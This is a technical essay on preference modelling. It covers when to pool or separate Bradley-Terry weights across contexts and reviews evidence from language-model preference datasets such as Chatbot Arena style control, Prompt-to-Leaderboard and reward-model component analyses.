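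Knowing something about the annotators makes it possible to recover the average. Shirali and colleagues propose asking one person of each type about the same pair and keeping only the unanimous answers. If two people have reward differences $d_1$ and $d_2$ between A and B, the odds that both pick A rather than both picking B are

$$\frac{\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)}{\sigma(-d_1)\,\sigma(-d_2)} = e^{d_1 + d_2}$$

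so the log-odds among unanimous answers equal the sum of the reward differences. In the college example, a panel of four high-income students and one low-income student would have log-odds of 4 − 10 = −6 for the tips, which correctly favours the grant information. But only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous. With more than three types, no training loss of the usual form can use the disagreements and still converge to the right answer.

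They tested the idea with simulated annotators who liked long, short or medium-length texts. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs. But they drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the cost of the discarded labels. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the results.

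### When a wrong common weight is the better estimate

The discussion so far has assumed that the pooled fit has unlimited data. With limited data, separate weights have a drawback too, because each is estimated from fewer comparisons. A common weight that is slightly wrong in every context may be closer to the truth than separate weights that are right on average but noisy.

Suppose two contexts have true weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ that differ by $\delta$, whether because of taste or because of noise. Equal samples give independent, unbiased estimates, each with variance $v$. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. For separate weights it is $v$. The pooled estimate is approximately the average of the two, which halves the variance but leaves each context with a bias of $\delta/2$. Its mean squared error is therefore

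$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac{\delta^2}{4}$$

This is less than $v$ when $\delta^2 < 2v$. The difference between two independent estimates has variance $2v$, so pooling gives the better estimate when the true difference is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference.

Suppose each comparison is between responses that differ by one unit of the attribute, and people's choices are close to evenly split. Each comparison then contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the precision of the estimate, so after $n$ comparisons per context, $v = 4/n$ and the threshold is $\sqrt{8/n}$.

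| Comparisons per context | Threshold for the difference | Error with separate weights | Pooled error, true difference 0.1 | Pooled error, true difference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | 0.0825 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.0004 | 0.0027 | 0.0627 |

Ignoring a difference of 0.1 almost halves the error with 100 comparisons per context, but multiplies it by almost seven with 10,000.

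The condition also holds when the samples are unequal, provided the pooled fit weights each estimate by its precision. If the estimates have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, pooling helps both contexts when $\delta^2 < v_1 + v_2$ and harms both otherwise. Either effect is larger in the context with fewer comparisons. With many equally sampled contexts, pooling lowers the average error when the standard deviation of the true weights is less than the standard error of a single context's estimate.

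An analyst who pools whenever the equal-coefficient test fails to reject will pool too often to minimize mean squared error. At the 5% level, the test rejects a common weight only if the estimated difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but pooling increases this error once the true difference exceeds one standard error. If the true difference is 1.5 standard errors, the test misses it about two thirds of the time, although pooling raises the mean squared error by more than 60%. The analyst cannot apply the one-standard-error threshold directly, because the true difference is unknown.

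### Partial pooling

Partial pooling avoids the choice between one weight and many. It treats the contexts' true weights as draws from a distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and moves each context's own estimate $b_c$ part of the way towards the mean:

$$\hat\beta_c = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}\,(b_c - m)$$

The fraction rises from near 0 toward 1 as the contexts differ more or the estimate becomes more precise. Suppose the weights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and one context's own estimate is 1.0. With $v = 4/n$ as before, the results are as follows.

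| Comparisons in the context | Fraction kept | Partially pooled weight | Average error, separate | Average error, common mean | Average error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.0004 |

The average error with partial pooling is $\tau^2 v/(\tau^2 + v)$, which is below both alternatives if $m$ and $\tau^2$ are right, but the analyst has to estimate them. The separate estimates vary both because the true weights differ and because of sampling error, so $\tau^2$ is roughly their observed variance minus $v$. If the estimates have a variance of 0.08 and $v$ is 0.04, then $\tau^2$ is 0.04. If the difference is negative, the analyst sets $\tau^2$ to zero, which amounts to full pooling. With only two or three contexts, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is very unreliable.

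Mixed logit applies the same idea to people. Its distribution of weights takes the place of $m$ and $\tau^2$, and the estimate for a person with only a few choices stays close to the population mean.

### Borrowing from related questions

Sometimes only one context matters and the others just supply extra data. *Multi-Attribute Preferences* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi, 2024) studies people who compare the same items on several questions, such as which food tastes better, which smells better and which they prefer overall. Each question, which the paper calls an attribute, is a comparison context in the terms used here. Each item has a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each question, and the aim is to estimate the rewards for the main question.

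Their method first pools the main question with related ones and fits a single list of rewards, $\hat u$. It then returns to the comparisons on the main question and finds the rewards $\alpha$ that minimise

$$L_0(\alpha) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\alpha - \hat u\|^2$$

Here $L_0$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the main question, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the pooled rewards. At $\lambda = 0$ the other questions have no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows the estimate approaches the pooled fit. Hermes and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on the main question.

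A screening step guards against harmful transfer. The analyst splits the comparisons on the main question into three parts, fits the model to two of them, once alone and once with data from one other question added, and checks which fit better predicts the third. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn, then keeps the other question if adding its data improved the predictions or worsened them by no more than a small tolerance. All comparisons by one respondent should go into the same part, because otherwise that person's remaining answers could make the added data look more useful than they are. A question on which people's preferences are exactly opposite to those on the main question will usually fail the screening, but the analyst can reverse its answers and try again.

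Hermes and colleagues prove a bound on the error that has two terms. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the related questions supply more data. The other is the distance between the pooled rewards and the true rewards for the main question, which more data from the same questions cannot reduce. The proof assumes that the pooled choice probabilities fit Bradley-Terry. Mixtures generally do not, so the simulations test the method without that assumption.

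In the table, "similarity limit" is the largest squared distance between the rewards for the main question and those for a question designed to be related. The other questions differ more from the main one. The errors are averages over 50 simulated datasets per setting and over different numbers of related questions.

| Items | Other questions | Comparisons per question | Similarity limit | Error, main question only | Error, pooling everything | Error, screening and correction |
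|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,500 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

With 500 comparisons, the method does hardly better than pooling everything, because the screening is noisy. With 1,000, it does much better than either alternative. In the last row, even the related questions can differ substantially, and the main question has plenty of data. Borrowing then does slightly more harm than good, though far less harm than full pooling.

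Hermes and colleagues also applied the method to comparisons of eba, a food made from cassava flour, by people in Cameroon and Nigeria. The eba was made from 13 varieties of cassava, and there were 1,200 comparisons for each of eight questions. All seven questions about properties such as colour, taste and firmness passed the screening, and using them changed the ranking of overall preference considerably. The variety Sape fell from first to seventh, and Game Changer rose from fifth to first. It is unclear which ranking is better. The screening tests each question separately and allows small losses, so it does not show that adding all seven together improves the predictions.

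### Rare contexts with high stakes

Pooling can reduce the average error across contexts while greatly increasing the error in one of them. Suppose there are ten contexts with 100 comparisons each. Nine have a true weight of 1, and the tenth has a true weight of 0.4. Separate estimates have a mean squared error of 0.04 in each context. Pooling reduces the average error to 0.036, but this combines a drop to 0.008 in the nine similar contexts with a rise to 0.296 in the tenth, more than seven times its error under separate estimation.

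Whether this is acceptable depends on how much errors in the tenth context matter. If the nine are requests for stories and the tenth is questions about drug doses, pooling is a poor choice. If an error about doses counts ten times as much as an error about stories, separate weights are better by a wide margin. With partial pooling, and $\tau^2$ set to the actual variance of the ten weights, the error in the tenth context is still about 0.09, more than double that of a separate estimate, because the formula treats an unusual weight as probable sampling error.

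The loss in Theorem 5.2 weights contexts by how often people make comparisons in them, which may not reflect the stakes. A developer can change this by counting each comparison from the rare context several times. In the length example, counting the second context's comparisons three times would give both contexts equal influence, but the fitted weight would then be 0, which is wrong for both. Counting them more than three times would give the weight the right sign for the second context and the wrong sign for the first. With only one fitted weight, reweighting can only move the error from one context to the other.

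Stakes that differ between people are harder to handle, because a pooled fit understates strong preferences, as it did for the students who needed the grant information. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against simply giving strong preferences more weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. When the developer knows the high-stakes context in advance, they can collect more comparisons there. Four hundred comparisons about drug doses would reduce the error of a separate weight from 0.04 to 0.01, and the developer would not have to assume that doses resemble stories.

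## Evidence from language-model preference data

People vote on language-model answers under many thousands of different prompts, so their votes can be used to test whether one set of weights is enough. Several research groups have compared a common fit with models that vary by prompt, task or criterion. The varying models usually predict better, but they could do so even if the weights were the same in every context. Contexts can also differ in noise, unmeasured attributes and who did the judging, and the larger models have more parameters.

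Multiplying every reward under a prompt by the same positive number never changes which of two responses has the higher reward. A prompt-specific scale alone therefore can't explain a gain in accuracy, the share of choices that a model predicts correctly, though it can explain a gain in log-likelihood.

### Common weights for style

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its original leaderboard was a Bradley-Terry fit with one score per language model. The research group LMSYS, which ran the site, then added four attributes of the answers: length in tokens (pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) calls this style control. The log-odds of an answer from model A against one from model B become

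$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

where $z_k$ compares the two answers on style attribute $k$. Each language model has its own constant $\beta$, much as the car and Swissmetro did, while the style weights $\gamma$ are the same for every prompt and every pair of models.

| Attributes included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
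| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the model includes all four attributes, length has by far the largest weight, and one unit of it multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.28. Leaving length out more than triples the weight of lists, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the weight of lists then includes part of the effect of length. The weight of length may likewise be inflated by factors the model leaves out. In an example from LMSYS, a step-by-step explanation could make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

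With all four attributes controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th on the leaderboard and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Small changes in rank deserve little attention. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes can reorder the top models.

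These results don't test whether the style weights are the same across contexts, because both leaderboards assume that they are. The results for harder prompts are weak evidence for that assumption. On those prompts, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. The same models moved in the same directions as in the overall results, which would be expected if style mattered about as much on hard prompts as on the rest.

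Before normalising the length attribute, LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by the sum of their lengths, so that 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short. This gives 0.33 for a 400-token answer against a 200-token answer, 0.33 for a 200-token answer against a 100-token answer, but only 0.60 for a 400-token answer against a 100-token answer. Giving each answer its own length score and taking differences cannot reproduce all three values, because the first two would have to add up to the third. Style control therefore lets the effect of an answer's length depend on the answer it is compared with, although for answers of similar length the attribute is almost exactly half the difference in log length.

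Style control is still in use. The site's operators now run it as a company, first called LMArena and then Arena. The company's *Arena-Rank* software package, released in February 2026, contains the code for all its leaderboards, including an extension of Bradley-Terry for the style-controlled ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

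Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as classified by a language model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suspects that this comes from users who ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. If so, a harsh tone has a positive weight for prompts like "roast me" and presumably a negative weight for most others, and a single weight fitted to all prompts averages the two.

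### Where the style weights differ

In August 2025, Arena dropped common style weights from the default version of its search leaderboard and used plain Bradley-Terry instead. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena had noticed that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it made the change while it studied the matter. The announcement included no figures.

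In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 12,652 votes on 13 models that search the web before answering, including normalised differences in the answers' attributes. The weight on length was 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 on factual lookups, such as a request for a date or a price.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in weight between factual lookups and the other prompts. Factual lookups make up 19.3% of the prompts. If they also receive 19.3% of the votes, they account for about 2,440 votes, and the weight on the remaining prompts must be around 0.38 to give the overall figure. The two weights then differ by 0.22, which is about five times the smallest standard error possible with that many votes when the attribute has a standard deviation of 1. Ties and the need to estimate each model's score increase the standard error, but it would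 have to be more than twice this minimum for the difference to become doubtful.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Users may vote more erratically on factual lookups, and ruling that out would require a second attribute, such as the number of citations (0.209 over all prompts). The units of length may also differ between the two fits. Answers to lookups average 168 words, against 393 for prompts that ask for analysis, and if the researchers normalised the length differences separately for lookups, one unit represents a different length difference in each fit. The fits may also leave out a relevant attribute, the amount of information, since extra words usually add information to a long analysis but add none to an answer that only needs a date.

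For about 800 conversations in Search Arena, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same weight (0.285 and 0.273), so a single weight for both would fit almost as well. This is worrying because it suggests that users reward the presence of a citation without checking it. With 800 votes, though, the standard error of the difference is at least about 0.1 if the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations are unrelated, so the analysis could have missed a fairly large difference.

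*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares whole datasets by measuring how strongly people's choices favour responses with a given trait. A positive number means that people favour the trait. MultiPref combines expert and non-expert votes, the second column contains votes from a general chatbot arena, and PRISM is the dataset with the question about the South African president.

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
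|---|---|---|---|
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More bold and italics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Most traits have similar strengths in all three datasets, but these rows are among those that differ most. Noise could explain why the arena figures for verbosity and bold text are about half those for MultiPref. In the last two rows, however, arena voters respond more than PRISM's participants to bold text and less to politeness, and the confidence intervals are too far apart for noise to explain either difference.

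Factors other than taste could still explain this result. PRISM's responses may have contained little bold text, giving participants few chances to choose for or against it. The prompts differ between the datasets, and so do the people, because PRISM recruited its participants whereas anyone can vote in an arena.

Even position bias depends on how the votes are collected. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any preference for the left or right answer in ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. In these votes it found a bias towards the answer on the left, and another towards models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies. It now includes an attribute for each bias in its fits for text, vision, search and document prompts. The attribute for the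 left-side bias is an interaction between position and context, like those used in the equal-coefficient test.

### Predicting scores from the prompt

An analyst can train a neural network to adjust the scores to each prompt instead of dividing prompts into categories. Frick and colleagues justify this by the number of votes that separate fits would need. A stable leaderboard needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and questions about the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts, so a separate fit for SQL would require roughly a million votes overall, and narrower topics would require even more.

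Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, starts from a small language model and replaces its final layer with one that produces a list of Bradley-Terry scores, one for each of 130 language models. For prompt $x$, the log-odds of model A against model B are

$$\theta_A(x) - \theta_B(x)$$

The ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which $\theta$ is the same for every prompt. The same network computes the scores for all prompts, so votes on one SQL question help predict votes on another. Frick and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on up to 1.5 million votes and tested them on 41,507 other votes comparing 34 widely used models.

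All the networks predicted the held-out votes substantially better than the common leaderboard did. The best network's improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin flip. Extra parameters alone don't explain this, because a network that only memorised its training votes would do worse on new ones. The networks also kept improving as they got larger and were trained on more votes.

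The gain is measured in log-likelihood, so some of it may come from learning how noisy each kind of prompt is. The next experiment shows that noise does not explain all of the gain. The researchers entered the networks in Chatbot Arena as routers, which send each prompt to whichever of 34 models has the highest predicted score. If only the noise level varied between prompts, the same model would come first every time, and a router could do no better than that model. All four routers beat the strongest single model, Gemini-exp-1206, in a test with 8,616 votes. The best router scored 1389 against Gemini's 1364. On the usual scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time.

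The order of the models changes with the prompt, but this doesn't show that people's weights change. Suppose people give accuracy and vividness a weight of 0.5 each for every prompt, and two models produce answers with the following scores.

| Prompt | Model A: accuracy, vividness | Model B: accuracy, vividness | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | 8, 2 | 4, 3 | 82% |
| Horror story | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | 12% |

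The models swap ranks because their answers have different attributes under the two prompts, even though what people want stays the same. Real models show the same pattern. Prompt-to-Leaderboard rates OpenAI's o1-mini much higher than GPT-4o on arithmetic and much lower on suspenseful horror stories, which could reflect differences in the models' abilities.

This reading has some direct support. Frick and colleagues also ran a router on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, and it scored higher than every individual model it could choose from. LiveBench scores don't depend on anyone's taste, so at least part of what the network learned from the votes is which models are good at which tasks. To find out whether the weights people give to attributes of an answer also change with the prompt, researchers would have to add measured attributes to the statistical model, as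 style control does, and let both the attributes' weights and each language model's score vary with the prompt.

For large categories, fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each category works as well as the network. Frick and colleagues combined the network's predictions for many prompts into a leaderboard for mathematics and another for Chinese. With 100 to 250 prompts, these leaderboards came close to those that ordinary Bradley-Terry produces from thousands of votes in each category. The network's advantage is in small categories, where it resembles partial pooling.

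One version of the method also addresses the zero point. Chatbot Arena lets users vote that both answers are bad, and Frick and colleagues set the probability of that vote to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_A(x)} + e^{\theta_B(x)}}$$

as if an imaginary bad model with a score of 0 were also competing. Two models that both score 0 would receive this vote a third of the time, and two that both score 2 only 6% of the time. Votes about a single prompt can then show that all the answers were poor, which a choice between A and B can't. It works across prompts only if users mean the same thing by "bad" everywhere.

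In February 2026, Arena released Max, a product that uses more than 5 million votes to route each prompt to the model best suited to it.

### Attribute scores with weights that depend on the prompt

Reward models that score several attributes separately come closer to the question of weights. ArmoRM (2024), one of the models in the Poolwise experiments, predicts 19 scores for each response, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, called a gating network, reads only the prompt and decides how much each score counts. In outline, the reward is

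$$r(x, y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, s_k(x, y)$$

where $s_k$ is the score for attribute $k$ and the weights $g_k(x)$ are positive and add up to 1. The attributes are the same for every prompt and the weights are free to vary, so this is the model with interactions from the equal-coefficient test, except that a network computes the interactions.

Comparing such a model with an ordinary reward model reveals little about the weights, because the two differ in their training data and in almost everything else. A better test keeps the 19 scores but replaces $g_k(x)$ with the single list of weights that best fits the same comparisons. A further check is to train the gating network with the prompts shuffled, which keeps the number of parameters the same but makes the input uninformative. If the real gating network predicts held-out choices more accurately than both alternatives, the prompt carries information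 about how to combine the scores.

The gating network might give correctness less weight for some kinds of prompt even if people care about it equally in all of them. The correctness scores are predictions, and a network that learned to score correctness on one kind of text may score it badly on another. The gating network would then predict people's choices better by giving the less reliable scores less weight. Comparing the scores with human grades for a sample of responses to each kind of prompt would show whether they are equally reliable.

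More recently, developers have taken up prompt-specific rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, each worth a number of points, and a language model checks which of them a response meets. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted. A rubric for a bedtime story would have no such criteria.

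When a rubric's criteria and points both change from prompt to prompt, the equal-coefficient restriction can't be applied because the prompts share no criteria whose coefficients could be set equal. A reward model that uses rubrics may do better only because "advises calling an ambulance" is a more precise attribute than "accuracy". People could value accuracy identically under both prompts, and the rubric could just specify what accuracy consists of in each. Setting all the points equal and measuring how much worse the predictions get would test whether the points matter, but the criteria would still differ between prompts.

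*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) instead shows GPT-4o a prompt, the two responses and which one won, and has it infer which qualities probably decided the choice. GPT-4o picks one of five options in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Under style, for example, it might pick conciseness or vividness. These labels vary with the prompt, but they are a language model's explanations of choices whose outcome it has already seen. If a concise response won because it was correct, GPT-4o could still credit its conciseness.

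### When the question changes

The clearest reason to expect different weights is that people were asked different questions. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people judged which response was more helpful, and in another they judged harmlessness. A polite refusal to explain how to pick a lock should do badly in the first part and well in the second, a reversal that noise alone could not produce.

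*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) fits a model to only the helpfulness part of the preference data. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons on 24 features, such as assertiveness, and a Bayesian logistic regression then estimated one weight per feature. The annotators were all asked to judge helpfulness, but the prompts and the annotators themselves still varied.

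Scoring the harmlessness part on the same 24 features would allow a proper test. A test of whether the weights are equal would have 24 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 36.4. The Swait-Louviere test of whether they are proportional would have 23 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 35.2. The remaining degree of freedom would test for a difference in noise.

Published weights from different preference datasets can seldom be compared directly. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model with 50 features to HH-RLHF and another to SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit comments. In HH-RLHF, the largest positive weights are for educational content (0.283) and clear, distinct sections (0.206). In SHP, they are for surprise (0.217) and greater length and detail (0.170). The method finds features separately in each dataset, so the two models have different feature lists.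 Surprise could have a similar weight in HH-RLHF if it were measured there, so these results don't establish that Reddit users value it more than Anthropic's annotators do.

People's judgments can also change with the way they are asked to compare responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had people rate responses separately and also pick the better of two, and the results sometimes disagreed. When people explained their judgments of 50 pairs, their explanations for choices were longer and focused on differences between the responses, while their explanations for ratings mostly covered each response's own strengths. In one case, people heavily penalised a response for being dense and not following the instructions when they rated it, but it did better when they compared the two directly. This fits the idea that a comparison draws attention to some attributes and away from others, but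 the evidence is a handful of examples, and near-ties would produce some disagreements anyway.

Some experiments use artificial raters so that the criteria behind each choice are known. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports a preliminary test with four such raters, each of which considers only one of four qualities that GPT-4 had scored: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The model learns features that all raters share and a separate set of weights for each rater. For a new rater, it estimates only the weights, using a few of that rater's choices. The test shows that such a method can recover different weights when they exist. It doesn't show how much real annotators differ, because the artificial raters were designed to differ.

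### Splitting preferences into components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to find the attributes as well as the weights. They start with a reward model's internal representation of each response, a list of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers. A standard reward model applies one set of weights, which they call a single head, to these numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the losing response's representation from the winning one's, then run a principal component analysis on the differences. This finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward function.

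To adapt to a new task, the method takes 5 or 15 labelled comparisons from that task, checks how well each of the first 100 directions predicts them, and combines the directions with weights

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of direction $i$ on those comparisons. The directions are shared by all tasks, and only the weights vary.

These directions mostly show how the responses in a pair tend to differ, so it isn't obvious that they are components of preference. Principal components depend on the product of each difference with itself, and swapping the winner and loser doesn't change that product. People's choices therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. Information about which differences people like comes from the reward model that supplied the representation and from the 5 or 15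 new labels.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), where each comparison has a criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. As a control, they applied the same reweighting to 100 random directions. The table gives the share of comparisons predicted correctly, with the random directions drawn from a uniform distribution.

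| Source of the representation | Test | Single head | Random directions, reweighted | Principal components, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.885 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.931 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |
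| gemma-2-9b-it | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |

The reweighted components did best in every row. Because the measure is accuracy, a difference in noise can't explain this. But the single head was not fitted to the 5 or 15 labelled comparisons from the task. With Gemma-2B-RM, random directions weighted using those comparisons achieved about two thirds of the gain on RewardBench and over 70% of it on RPR. Most of that model's improvement therefore came from fitting weights to the task at all, and the principal components supplied the rest. For gemma-2-9b-it, Luo and colleagues report improvements over the single head of 7.8% and 26%, but those percentages match the improvement over random directions. The relative gains over the single head are 9% and 7%.

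On RewardBench, the larger reward model leaves little for separate weights to do.

| RewardBench category | Single head, Llama3-8B-RM | Principal components, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| Chat Hard | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Safety | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Reasoning | 0.920 | 0.914 |

One common set of weights did as well as weights fitted to each category in three of the four categories, including safety, where one might have expected a conflict with helpfulness. The entire gain from separate weights comes from the fourth category, Chat Hard. Many of its pairs contain a response that looks good but fails to do what the user asked, so the worse response has the surface qualities that usually accompany a good answer. Fitting weights to a few such pairs will reduce the weight on those qualities. This corrects for how the test was built, so the gain can arise even if people want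 the same things from a chatbot when the prompt is hard.

RPR is better evidence that weights differ, because its criteria cover different qualities. The fitted weights for scientific rigour and storytelling had a correlation of −0.35, while those for storytelling and humour had a correlation of about 0.87. A developer could probably use one set of weights for storytelling and humour. Still, the single head on Llama3-8B-RM predicted 84% of the RPR choices. Either the same response is often better on all five criteria, or the representation already reflects which qualities suit the prompt, just as a neural reward model can learn a separate weight for length in medical answers.

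Luo and colleagues also looked for individual directions that match a criterion. With Gemma-2B-RM, the best of 100 directions predicted 79.8% of the choices for user-friendliness, against 50.6% for the single head. They picked that direction using the test comparisons, which inflates its score. With 80 comparisons, the best of 100 random guessers would be right about 64% of the time. The direction scored well above that, so it is probably related to user-friendliness, but its true accuracy is likely to be lower than 79.8%. The names that such studies give to their components call for similar caution, because a direction that predicts humour in 80 or so comparisons may be tracking informality or exclamation marks.
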